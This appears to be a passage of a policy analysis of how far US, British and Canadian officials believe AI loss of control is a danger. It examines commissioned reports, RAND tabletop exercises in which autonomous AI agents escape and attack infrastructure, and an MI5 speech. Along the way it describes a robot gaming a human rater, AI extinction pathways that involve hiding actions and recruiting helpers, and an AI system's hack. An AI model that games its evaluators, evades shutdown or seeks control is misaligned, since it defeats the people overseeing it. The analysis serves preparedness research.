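The spring call, the U.S. State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, came out within weeks of Gladstone's report. It sought to protect AI developers better from hackers and disloyal staff, with a trial at a company outside the United States. Gladstone had also warned about stolen models, but a nonproliferation office would likely worry about theft anyway. The autumn call, the U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular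 Models and Leveraging Nonproliferation Opportunities*, was about "nefarious actors" who might use drug-discovery models to find new poisons. In June 2026 the bureau, since renamed, was still handling applicants' questions about a call with the same title, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026).

AI did become part of the bureau's work. The bureau had asked about misuse and misalignment, and Gladstone had warned it about both, but the project descriptions in the two 2024 calls concern only misuse. The $6 million on offer was 24 times the price of the original study.

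The bureau's staff may have left out misalignment because the warning about loss of control did not persuade them. They may also have left it out because their job is to stop the spread of weapons, and a model that disobeys its developer does not fit that job well. They may have thought the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was better placed to deal with it. Suppose staff who believed the warning would still have left misalignment out half the time, while staff who did not would have left it out 95% of the time. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.53, which lowers a 50% chance that they believed the warning to about 34%. The same office wrote both calls under the same mandate, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

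### The study that Congress required

Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to produce its study. Senators Portman and Peters introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), and former national security officials called for its passage in an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2022). It became law that December as part of a larger defense act. The department would have had to produce a study even if nobody there was worried about AI, so the study's existence is evidence of what Congress wanted to know.

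Under the U.S. Code, the secretary had one year to report on risks to human civilization over the next 30 years, and must repeat the report every ten years. The secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment with a long list of officials, including the president's national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence.

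The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies" as examples of threats, but doesn't single out AI there. Willis and colleagues write that FEMA and the department's Science and Technology Directorate requested a study focusing on AI and the five other hazards, with synthetic biology included under pandemics. This request from officials suggests, though only weakly, that somebody at the department, perhaps after talking to RAND, considered AI the emerging technology that most needed its own chapter.

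The Science and Technology Directorate sponsored the report, and RAND produced it at a research center it runs for the department. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) dates the report's publication to about the end of October 2024, some ten months after the legal deadline. Its disclaimer, that the results "do not necessarily reflect" official opinion, is slightly softer than Gladstone's.

### What RAND meant by "entropy and chaos"

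Willis and colleagues at RAND summarized the unclassified studies of each hazard that they found in research databases. Congress had asked for estimates of likelihood where these were "reasonably feasible and credible", and the RAND team gave some for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have left a geological record. It gave none of its own for AI, arguing that the risk is entirely new, that polling experts would not make up for the missing evidence, and that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed.

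The RAND report instead describes how AI could cause harm. It compares AI to gas poured on a fire because AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical force of its own. AI could help people who want to cause a catastrophe, or it could influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. The report illustrates this conflict with an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer rewarding its successes. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have grabbed it. The report therefore accepts that misalignment happens. In a more serious example, a faulty AI system warns a leader of incoming enemy missiles, and the leader orders a nuclear strike in response.

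In this context, they remarked that AI adds "entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems that humans face". They meant that existing or near-future systems could make wars, pandemics and financial crashes more likely, even without superintelligence. AI could also make some of these problems easier to solve. They did not think there was enough evidence that the added disorder would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

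They were more dismissive of an AI takeover, calling its likelihood over 100 years unknowable and describing such catastrophe scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

The evidence for the 30-year judgment is thin. The report cites two sources for it, one about AI consciousness and one about whether large language models' "emergent abilities" are a mirage. Judging by their titles, neither is a study of whether AI could take over. On the same page, the report describes a survey in which 80 participants, 32 of them with AI expertise, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, which is within the 30 years. Elsewhere, it warns that low confidence does not mean low probability. "No compelling evidence" is therefore best read as a comment on the state of the research in 2024, before incidents such as the hack by OpenAI's system in July 2026.

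They suggested ways to respond to and recover from every other hazard, but for AI they wrote that this was "not applicable" because the paths to disaster were too unclear. Other RAND researchers disagreed. Somani and colleagues studied how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies, and RAND has run crisis exercises on the subject. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists loss of human control alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons. So one RAND report may not represent the views of RAND as a whole, just as one document may not represent the views of a whole ministry.

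### RAND's separate study of human extinction

In 2025 RAND also published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he proposed the project himself. He doesn't mention a government client or say who paid. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, partly for a research fund on emerging technology and security, but its description of the gift doesn't mention this study, so the gift doesn't prove that the foundation paid for it. RAND does a lot of government work, but without evidence that a government office asked for this study, readers can't use it to infer what officials believe.

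Vermeer's three-person team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try.

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
- Engineered pandemics were a plausible route. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases could be deadlier. AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
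- Ordinary climate change would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, but his team gave no probability.

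The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system that had taken control could use human helpers against the rest of the population and hunt down survivors over centuries. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the idea that isolated communities would survive. But it assumes that the AI system already has lasting control, and whether that can happen is what matters most to a security agency. Vermeer's team considered only extinction, so even a permanent loss of control would not have counted if some people survived.

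### Why two reports for one government differ so much

The contractors had different interests. Gladstone's business was briefing officials about AI, and it recommended that the government spend heavily on educating them. Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out, and he launched a political action committee for AI safety legislation the day it was released. But the Harrises had left their own AI company to work on these risks, which is some evidence that they were sincere. RAND has a continuing relationship with Homeland Security and a broad team of risk analysts, so it had less to gain from making AI look worse than the other five hazards.

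The offices also asked different questions. The State Department told bidders to address misalignment, so a report that ignored it would not have met the request. Homeland Security needed a study of threats to civilization, which might have excluded an AI system that shut down one country's hospitals and ports for a month. Even within the State Department, the topics depended on who requested the report and who wrote it. The department's International Security Advisory Board wrote another AI report at the request of the under secretary for arms control. According to ExecutiveGov, its headings include nuclear weapons, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons and supply chains. Of these, autonomous weapons come closest to loss of control.

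A report's method also affects what it can find. Gladstone interviewed people at AI companies, so it could learn about private worries and unpublished work, but readers can't check most of what it heard. Its results also depended on whom it chose to interview, though Harris says the interviewees included skeptics. RAND reviewed published studies, which readers can check, but such a review is almost bound to find little evidence about an accident that has never happened.

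The most important disagreement is over what to do when evidence is lacking. Harris and colleagues call the timing and degree of risk "highly uncertain" and argue that the government needs "a wide margin of safety" because the harm could be irreversible. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and recommend more research, although they too list a pause in AI development as an option. Someone could accept nearly all the facts in both reports and still be unsure which recommendation to follow. The difference in recommendations is therefore poor evidence that the two departments saw the danger differently.

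### Signs that officials absorbed a report

The clearest sign that a commissioned report influenced policy is a later directive that follows a recommendation the commissioning office would probably not have thought of itself. Biden's NSM-25 is weak evidence that Gladstone's report had such influence. The memorandum, signed eight months after Gladstone delivered the report, told the AI Safety Institute to test models for autonomy, but Biden's 2023 order had already mentioned evading human control four months before the report was finished. The later directives do not include the report's most distinctive recommendations, the cap on computing power and compulsory licensing.

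FEMA's planning is the place to look for the government's response to the RAND study. The 2022 law requires the department to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. RAND gave the planners nothing on how to recover from an AI disaster. If they include a plan for one anyway, that would be stronger evidence of concern than anything in the study, because they would have gone further than their contractor did.

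A later budget line is evidence that officials accepted a report's warning only if the money addresses the same danger. More funding to protect models from theft, for example, doesn't show that officials accepted a warning about models that resist their developers. A second contract for the firm that wrote the report is also weak evidence, because the office may just have liked the firm's work.

Reused wording can show that officials read a report. "Loss of control" is too common a phrase to trace, but Gladstone's "AI breakout timeline" is unusual enough to search for. It means the time someone would need to train a model from scratch to match the current best. Finding the phrase in a later directive would suggest that officials copied it, though an official can borrow a convenient phrase without believing the argument behind it.

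Homeland Security's next assessment is due by December 2033. If the department asks its contractor how to recover from a loss of control, the request will be better evidence of officials' views than the contractor's answer.

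## Reading exercises in which officials face a rogue AI

A commissioned report gives the contractor's opinions, but a tabletop exercise also includes what officials themselves say. The organizers assign players to government posts, describe an invented crisis and ask them what they would do. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise about AI agents that escape human control and attack the United States. Of its 50 players, 17 were current or former officials.

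An exercise like this can show what officials would want in such a crisis and what they would find missing. It can't show how likely they think the crisis is, because the organizers tell them it has already begun. Surveys are a more direct way to ask about likelihood.

### What war games reveal about their players

The political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend war games for studying rare events and subjects on which evidence is hard to observe. An AI system attacking a country fits both descriptions. The three define a war game as having human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. In *Article Review 157*, Tecott (2022) summarizes their case for the method, which is that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than most survey respondents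 do, argue with each other as officials would, and face the consequences of their choices.

Tecott cautions that players who know the danger isn't real may not think like leaders in a real crisis, and that their behavior in one scenario may not carry over to another. Tecott also finds a tension in the advice that designers should "strive for realism, not prediction", since a game that reveals the causes of behavior ought to help predict it. A game about rogue AI could help predict how a committee would respond once it knew that an AI system had escaped, without helping to predict whether a system will escape.

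Good records of a game can reveal the players' reasons as well as their choices. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The officials avoided launching nuclear weapons partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. These records are valuable evidence of what officials believed about using nuclear weapons, but not of how likely they thought a war was, because the organizers had supplied the crisis.

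Even when officials make a clear choice in a game, people who aren't officials may choose the same way. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider said that experience matters less the more a game is about broad strategy, and that many of her undergraduates play much as practitioners do. Her team has also run a game with about 300 players on how people use AI-enabled weapons in a crisis between the United States and China. Players generally didn't trust the AI and preferred some human oversight, even if that made them less effective. The team also had large language models play, and the models mostly chose human control too. If officials, students and chatbots all make the same choice, an official is about as likely to make it with or without a special worry about AI, so the choice is hardly evidence of one.

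### How the Robot Insurgency exercise worked

The exercise with the escaped AI agents is called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The exercise is part of RAND's Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though specialists disagree about the definition. The "Day After" method is much older, and RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes its earlier use in studies of nuclear proliferation.

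Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND asked for only "light roleplay". A player acting as the secretary of state represented the State Department's interests but was free to depart from them. A remark in the exercise is therefore not a department's position, and it may not be the player's own opinion either.

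RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. According to a fictional intelligence assessment, there have been similar attacks worldwide. The government does not know who is responsible. The players discuss who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack, using options that their imaginary staffs have prepared.

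In the second turn, set a week later, the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what the president should do now. The scenario meets all the definitions of loss of control discussed earlier, although the players never learn whether the agents are pursuing aims of their own or malfunctioning.

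RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn can't prevent the events of the second. A committee that shut down every robot in California would get the same bad news as one that did nothing. The exercise therefore lacks one of the features in the academic definition of a war game. Players could also recommend drastic measures without facing the consequences, so even their boldest recommendation falls well short of an action whose consequences they would have to bear.

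### Mobilizing against China or working with it

In all four runs, players tried to work out who was behind the first attack, and Smith and colleagues list possible Chinese involvement as part of the first key issue. The players' preferred response depended heavily on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, rapid cooperation with China would be needed to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

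Players saw that the government could not easily mobilize against China while asking for its help. In every run, they said that a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI would be useful and that the two governments should set it up before a crisis. This request is more informative than a request for better cyber defenses, because American security officials have little institutional interest in closer ties with their main competitor. But it only shows what players thought governments should do if an AI system escapes, and an official could want a back channel while thinking the chance of an escape is tiny.

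The players' attention to China was also not entirely spontaneous, because the briefing gave them a reason to suspect foreign governments. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government is considering military options against "implicated state actors".

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Outsiders therefore can't tell from such measures alone whether a government is worried about a rogue AI. A government that hardens its power grid against cyberattacks may fear China, criminals, a rogue AI or all of them.

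### The missing shutdown plans

In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines infected in the attack but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that had made and sold them, some of them foreign. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. In two runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

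After learning about the AI agents, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government might be unable to coordinate any response. Players in two runs disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

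Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and thought the country had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

This is probably the most useful finding in the report, because former deputy secretaries and serving officials are in a good position to know whether such a plan exists. They could still be wrong, since the plan might be secret or belong to an office that nobody in the room had worked for. RAND says it invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Homeland Security is not among them, though it is responsible for the list of critical sectors that the players had to use.

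Even if there is no plan, that reveals little about what officials believe. They may think a rogue AI is impossible or far off, or they may assume that another team is dealing with it, as the officials the Harris brothers briefed in 2021 did.

In every run, some players also argued that the United States would need more AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans for developing it quickly in an emergency. So a government that speeds up its AI programs after an incident may still take the danger seriously, but believe it can fight the first AI system only with another one.

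### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues give the number of players of each kind in each run. The totals are:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
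| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The table doesn't separate serving officials from former ones.

The report almost always attributes opinions to "participants", so the many participants who thought current capabilities were insufficient could have been former deputy secretaries or junior analysts. A headline saying that national security officials believe the United States could not stop a rogue AI would go beyond this evidence.

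According to the report, players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut AI systems down and wanted to cooperate with China. One run had 11 officials and another had 11 analysts and one official, which allows a rough comparison of the two groups. Their agreement makes the conclusions look more robust as advice, but it also suggests, as Schneider's experience does, that the scenario leads most well-informed people to the same conclusions, whether or not they have worked in government.

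Fifty players is also a small sample. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested whether new technologies make nuclear war more likely using 580 players, who according to Schneider played in about 115 teams. RAND's players sat in four groups and heard each other's arguments, so their opinions were not independent, and for many purposes the exercise is closer to four observations than to 50.

RAND started with officials whose offices had dealt significantly with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by other invitees or by its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is sensible for an exercise meant to generate ideas, but it makes the players a poor sample of the national security establishment, because an official who thinks rogue AI is science fiction is less likely to be invited or to accept.

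The effect can be large. Suppose 20% of officials take the danger seriously and are three times as likely as the others to take part in the exercise. About 43% of the officials in the exercise would then take the danger seriously.

### Did anyone suspect a rogue AI before being told?

The first turn could have been a good test of what players believed, because the culprit was still unknown. If officials had raised the possibility of a rogue AI without prompting, that would suggest they already considered it a realistic danger.

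Smith and colleagues come close to reporting this. They write that players' preferred responses depended on whether they believed the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or another source. They discuss these suspects under a heading about uncertainty in the first turn, but they don't say who first mentioned a rogue AI, or when. The comparison could come partly from the end of the second turn, when the facilitator asked players to look back at their earlier decisions.

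The briefing may also have led players to suspect a rogue AI. According to the synopsis, in the first turn the government is already considering shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents". Those agents could be working for a foreign state, but mentioning them could easily make players wonder whether they are working for anyone. Many players probably also knew that the exercise belonged to a series about AGI.

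An example with invented numbers shows how much such hints matter. Suppose a player hears only about a mysterious cyberattack and immediately suggests a rogue AI. Perhaps 30% of officials who take the danger seriously would do that, and 5% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a reader who started with a 50% estimate that this player takes the danger seriously would raise it to 86%. If the player knows that the exercise is about AGI, the figures might be 80% and 60%. The ratio is then only 1.3, and the estimate rises from 50% to 57%.

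RAND could run a better test fairly cheaply. It could invite officials to an exercise on infrastructure attacks, leave AI out of the title and the first briefing, and record each player's list of suspects before the discussion starts. As Tecott notes, researchers can also vary one detail between groups to measure its effect. RAND could tell half of the groups that the attack used AI agents and not mention AI to the rest. In future runs, RAND plans to give some players better tools for attributing the attack. This would help it study preparedness but would make the first turn even less useful for studying belief.

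### When the AI is a tool or a prize

An AI system in an exercise can be an actor that does harm nobody ordered, a tool that people use to do harm, or a target that people attack. Only exercises in which it is an actor are directly about loss of control, and these are not the norm even in RAND's series. RAND's Rich Girven wrote that the team had conducted 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios, and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

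In the Two Moonshots scenario, the United States and China race to develop AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. The scenario begins when American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to try to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

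Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety risks were more willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. These preferences may be better evidence of what players believed than anything in Robot Insurgency, because the organizers did not tell these players that the AI had escaped. They had to decide for themselves how much that danger mattered compared with a Chinese lead, a question that public documents mostly leave open.

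However, the published summary doesn't show how many players took each side or which of them were officials. "Safety risks" could also include more than loss of control. And players lose nothing by recommending that a government give up an advantage over China for this reason, while a government that did so would be making a real sacrifice.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, AI is a tool. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. People lose control of the virus rather than the AI, so this is not a case of AI loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether AI is a "force multiplier or a game changer" for biological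 threats, which is close to Klippenstein's question about whether AI only magnifies old dangers. They had more room to discuss the question than a page of a threat assessment allows, and they treated it as open.

Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise. The title could describe an attack by AI agents or by people using AI, so readers cannot classify the exercise without knowing what the players heard in the briefing.

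RAND has used the same method with serving officials in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety constraints and that anyone can download.

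These players are more useful than Robot Insurgency's to a reader interested in officials, but the scenario is about misuse rather than loss of control. The officials had no independent way to assess the model's risks and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in reassuring them. They would have the same problem if the model started to act against its developer's wishes. The players also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one.

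### The Canadian exercise

On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They considered five possible futures for AI by 2030. In one, humans cannot control one or more superintelligent systems, and the stated implication is an "existential risk to humanity".

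A central government office co-hosting such a workshop is better evidence of official views than individual officials accepting a think tank's invitation. Somebody at the Privy Council Office was willing to be associated with a program that explicitly included rogue superintelligence. But the office may have been more interested in the other four scenarios, which include a war between powers with superintelligent AI and the risk of global tyranny under whoever controls a single superintelligent system.

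Rogue superintelligence was on the list because of how the organizers chose scenarios. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 futures. They deliberately picked mostly extreme ones, because these are harder to deal with and people tend to neglect them. So a scenario's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone thought it likely.

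For the less advanced systems, they used only the controllable versions, partly because control seemed more feasible there. This left out most of the milder forms of loss of control. One scenario covered AI gradually displacing humans from decision-making, but none clearly covered a system short of superintelligence that locked staff out of hospitals and ports for a month. An official who worried about such a system but found superintelligence far-fetched would have had little chance to say so.

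Participants also received a background paper before they arrived. The published description of the scenarios, adapted from that paper, calls human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely" if such systems arrive soon. An official who agreed with this during the workshop might have already believed it or might have picked it up from the paper.

The recommendations include preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list this among the ideas that participants raised, but the workshop's Chatham House Rule forbids revealing who said what. An AI researcher may have suggested it while the intelligence officials stayed silent. According to its disclaimer, the report may not reflect the views of all participants or their organizations. The organizers also argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence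 within five years would make it irresponsible to ignore the possibility, but this is their own argument and not an estimate by Canadian officials.

### Exercises that governments ran themselves

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run two tabletop exercises on AI. The first simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. About 150 specialists, including some from abroad, took part across the two exercises.

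CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises in which the AI was most likely a target, or a way for an attacker to get into other systems. Their stated aim went "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", which could in principle include an AI system acting on its own. But the exercises led to a playbook on sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, and software vulnerabilities matter mainly because attackers exploit them.

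CISA's exercises are unusual because they helped produce a plan, the playbook, which describes what CISA may do after a company shares information. RAND's players only asked for plans. If an agency ever runs an exercise on an AI system that resists shutdown and then assigns a named office to write the missing plan, that would reach level 3 on the scale of commitment.

In July 2026, American lawmakers played a war game about a Taiwan crisis at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game*, Chinese hackers in the game used AI to attack ports, railways and airports. The AI was again a tool, and lawmakers are not part of the national security establishment.

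| Exercise | Organizers | Players | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | 50, including 17 current or former officials | Actor |
| Two Moonshots | RAND | Six groups | Prize in a race |
| Viral Uplift | RAND | 119 officials, analysts and other experts | Tool |
| FlowGPT sessions | RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Tool |
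| Ottawa workshop | Privy Council Office and a think tank | About 30, including security officials | Actor in one scenario of five |
| CISA tabletops | CISA | About 150 specialists | Probably target |
| Taiwan crisis game | A think tank | US lawmakers | Tool |

The exercise that concentrates on a rogue AI was a think tank's own initiative. In the exercises that government bodies helped design, people mostly used or attacked AI. This is only mild evidence that governments prioritize misuse over loss of control, because CISA's job is to protect computer systems from attackers and governments do not have to publish their exercises. A defense ministry seriously worried about losing control of its own AI might well rehearse for it in secret.

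### How organizers shape the results

Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024) quotes an essay that argues organizers can influence a war game through their choice of players, rules and scenarios. The essay discusses a game on Taiwan that Representative Mike Gallagher, a critic of China, held for a congressional committee. Gallagher concluded from it that the United States needed to "arm Taiwan to the teeth", while the committee was considering a large package of military aid to Taiwan. An article from the Hoover Institution likewise describes war games as a tool that advocates use to advance their agendas.

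RAND's February 2025 paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that the government prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control. Joel Predd co-wrote both that paper and the Robot Insurgency report. So when players in the exercise say that the government needs a contingency plan, they are agreeing with what the organizers already thought. Nothing suggests that RAND rigged the exercise, and Smith and colleagues openly say that they chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control". The players may be right, but a reader would learn more from a result that surprised the organizers.

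Several of the donors behind the exercises are concerned about AI risk. RAND started the work itself and paid for it with its own income and gifts from supporters, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded research on existential risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but they do influence which exercises take place. Robot Insurgency is therefore evidence of concern at RAND and among its donors, whereas the State Department's 2022 tender shows concern inside a government office. One advantage of having no government client is that RAND did not have to please an agency with the report.

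Readers also depend on the organizers to report what players said. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that war game reports from the 1960s often included verbatim notes, which conveyed how players felt. In one, General Curtis LeMay talked of bombing Vietnam "back into the Stone Age". Modern reports are usually polished summaries, partly because agencies stopped using stenographers and partly because such remarks embarrassed the people who made them.

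RAND's report has no transcript either. A notetaker wrote down the issues, capabilities and plans that players discussed, including some that the discussion only implied, and analysts worked from those notes. When the report mentions a need for better tools to analyze AI models, a player may have asked for them, or an analyst may have inferred the need from players' confusion. The defense website War on the Rocks argues that a game's value lies largely in how and why players reach their decisions, and that the discussion afterwards is essential for finding out. Someone studying officials' beliefs would want that information, but the report's lists of capabilities don't show whether players found the scenario frightening or laughable.

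In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to reports that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major cyberattack, and argues that journalists treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. He points to a RAND exercise from the 1990s in which Iran devastated its neighbors and the United States with cyberattacks. When the United States did go to war with Iran, he writes, cyberattacks were the least effective part of Iran's response. RAND had not predicted that war, so this doesn't discredit the exercise as preparation. But it does show why a vivid scenario, even from a respected organization, is poor evidence of what will happen or what officials expect.

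### Exercises can change what officials believe

An exercise can also give officials the belief that a reader hopes to measure. In 1964 some of President Johnson's most senior officials took part in the Sigma war games on Vietnam, including Curtis LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the CIA director John McCone. Lower-ranking players met daily for two weeks and made recommendations to these officials. The games suggested, correctly, that gradual escalation would be slow, expensive and not very effective.

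Schneider says the senior players ignored the results and then supported the policies that had failed in the game. War on the Rocks reports that the games strongly influenced many players, and that CIA Director McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball both documented the effect on their thinking. Both accounts can be true if some players changed their minds but could not change the policy. In that case, someone who judged the administration's beliefs by its actions would have missed McCone's doubts.

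By 2026, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reported hundreds of RAND simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. Some officials who now say they worry about rogue AI may have started worrying during one of those simulations. Their concern would be just as real, but a reader who treated the exercise and the later statement as independent evidence would be counting RAND's scenario twice.

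## Comparing the American record with Britain and China

RAND's players discussed a rogue AI because the organizers had written one into the scenario. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the subject himself, though no law required him to. On October 16, 2025, he told an invited audience at MI5's London headquarters that the service needed to examine the possible future danger of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". No American threat assessment since at least 2023 had mentioned human control of AI.

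British and Chinese officials face much the same technology as American ones. If they describe it differently, the difference could come from their office's responsibilities, their government's drafting habits, what political leaders want to hear, or what the officials believe, but probably not from the threat itself.

### How McCallum hedged

*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) discusses AI after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and introduces it as "one last risk I can't ignore". McCallum starts with misuse, such as terrorists' propaganda and states' attempts to manipulate elections. He then describes MI5's own use of AI, for example to find the one picture among many that shows a gun. After that, he discusses autonomous systems for nine sentences.

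McCallum hedged heavily, calling the risks "potential" and "future" and saying that the systems "may" evade control. He said he was a tech optimist and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". British intelligence analysts have a scale of probability terms much like ODNI's, on which a "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%, but he used none of those terms for loss of control. The passage shows that he thought loss of control was possible and worth preparing for, but not how likely he thought it was.

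The hedges also show that McCallum raised the subject despite expecting that it might be sensationalized. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scare-mongering", and the report in Insurance Journal (2025) did put his remarks next to warnings of a "Terminator" future. The prospect of such coverage gives officials a small reason to avoid the subject.

McCallum added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it. That covers both a malfunction and a system with aims of its own, and the words "non-human" and "autonomous" rule out ordinary misuse. His remarks are clearly at level 2 on the scale of commitment.

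News reports made the speech sound more like level 3 or 4. LBC (2025) reported that British spies "have begun work on tackling" rogue AI. McCallum had said that MI5 needed to "scope out" the risk and that people would expect the agencies to be "thinking deeply" about it. He finished with "We're on the case", which gave the report some basis, but he announced no office, deadline or budget.

### What a speech shows that a cleared report does not

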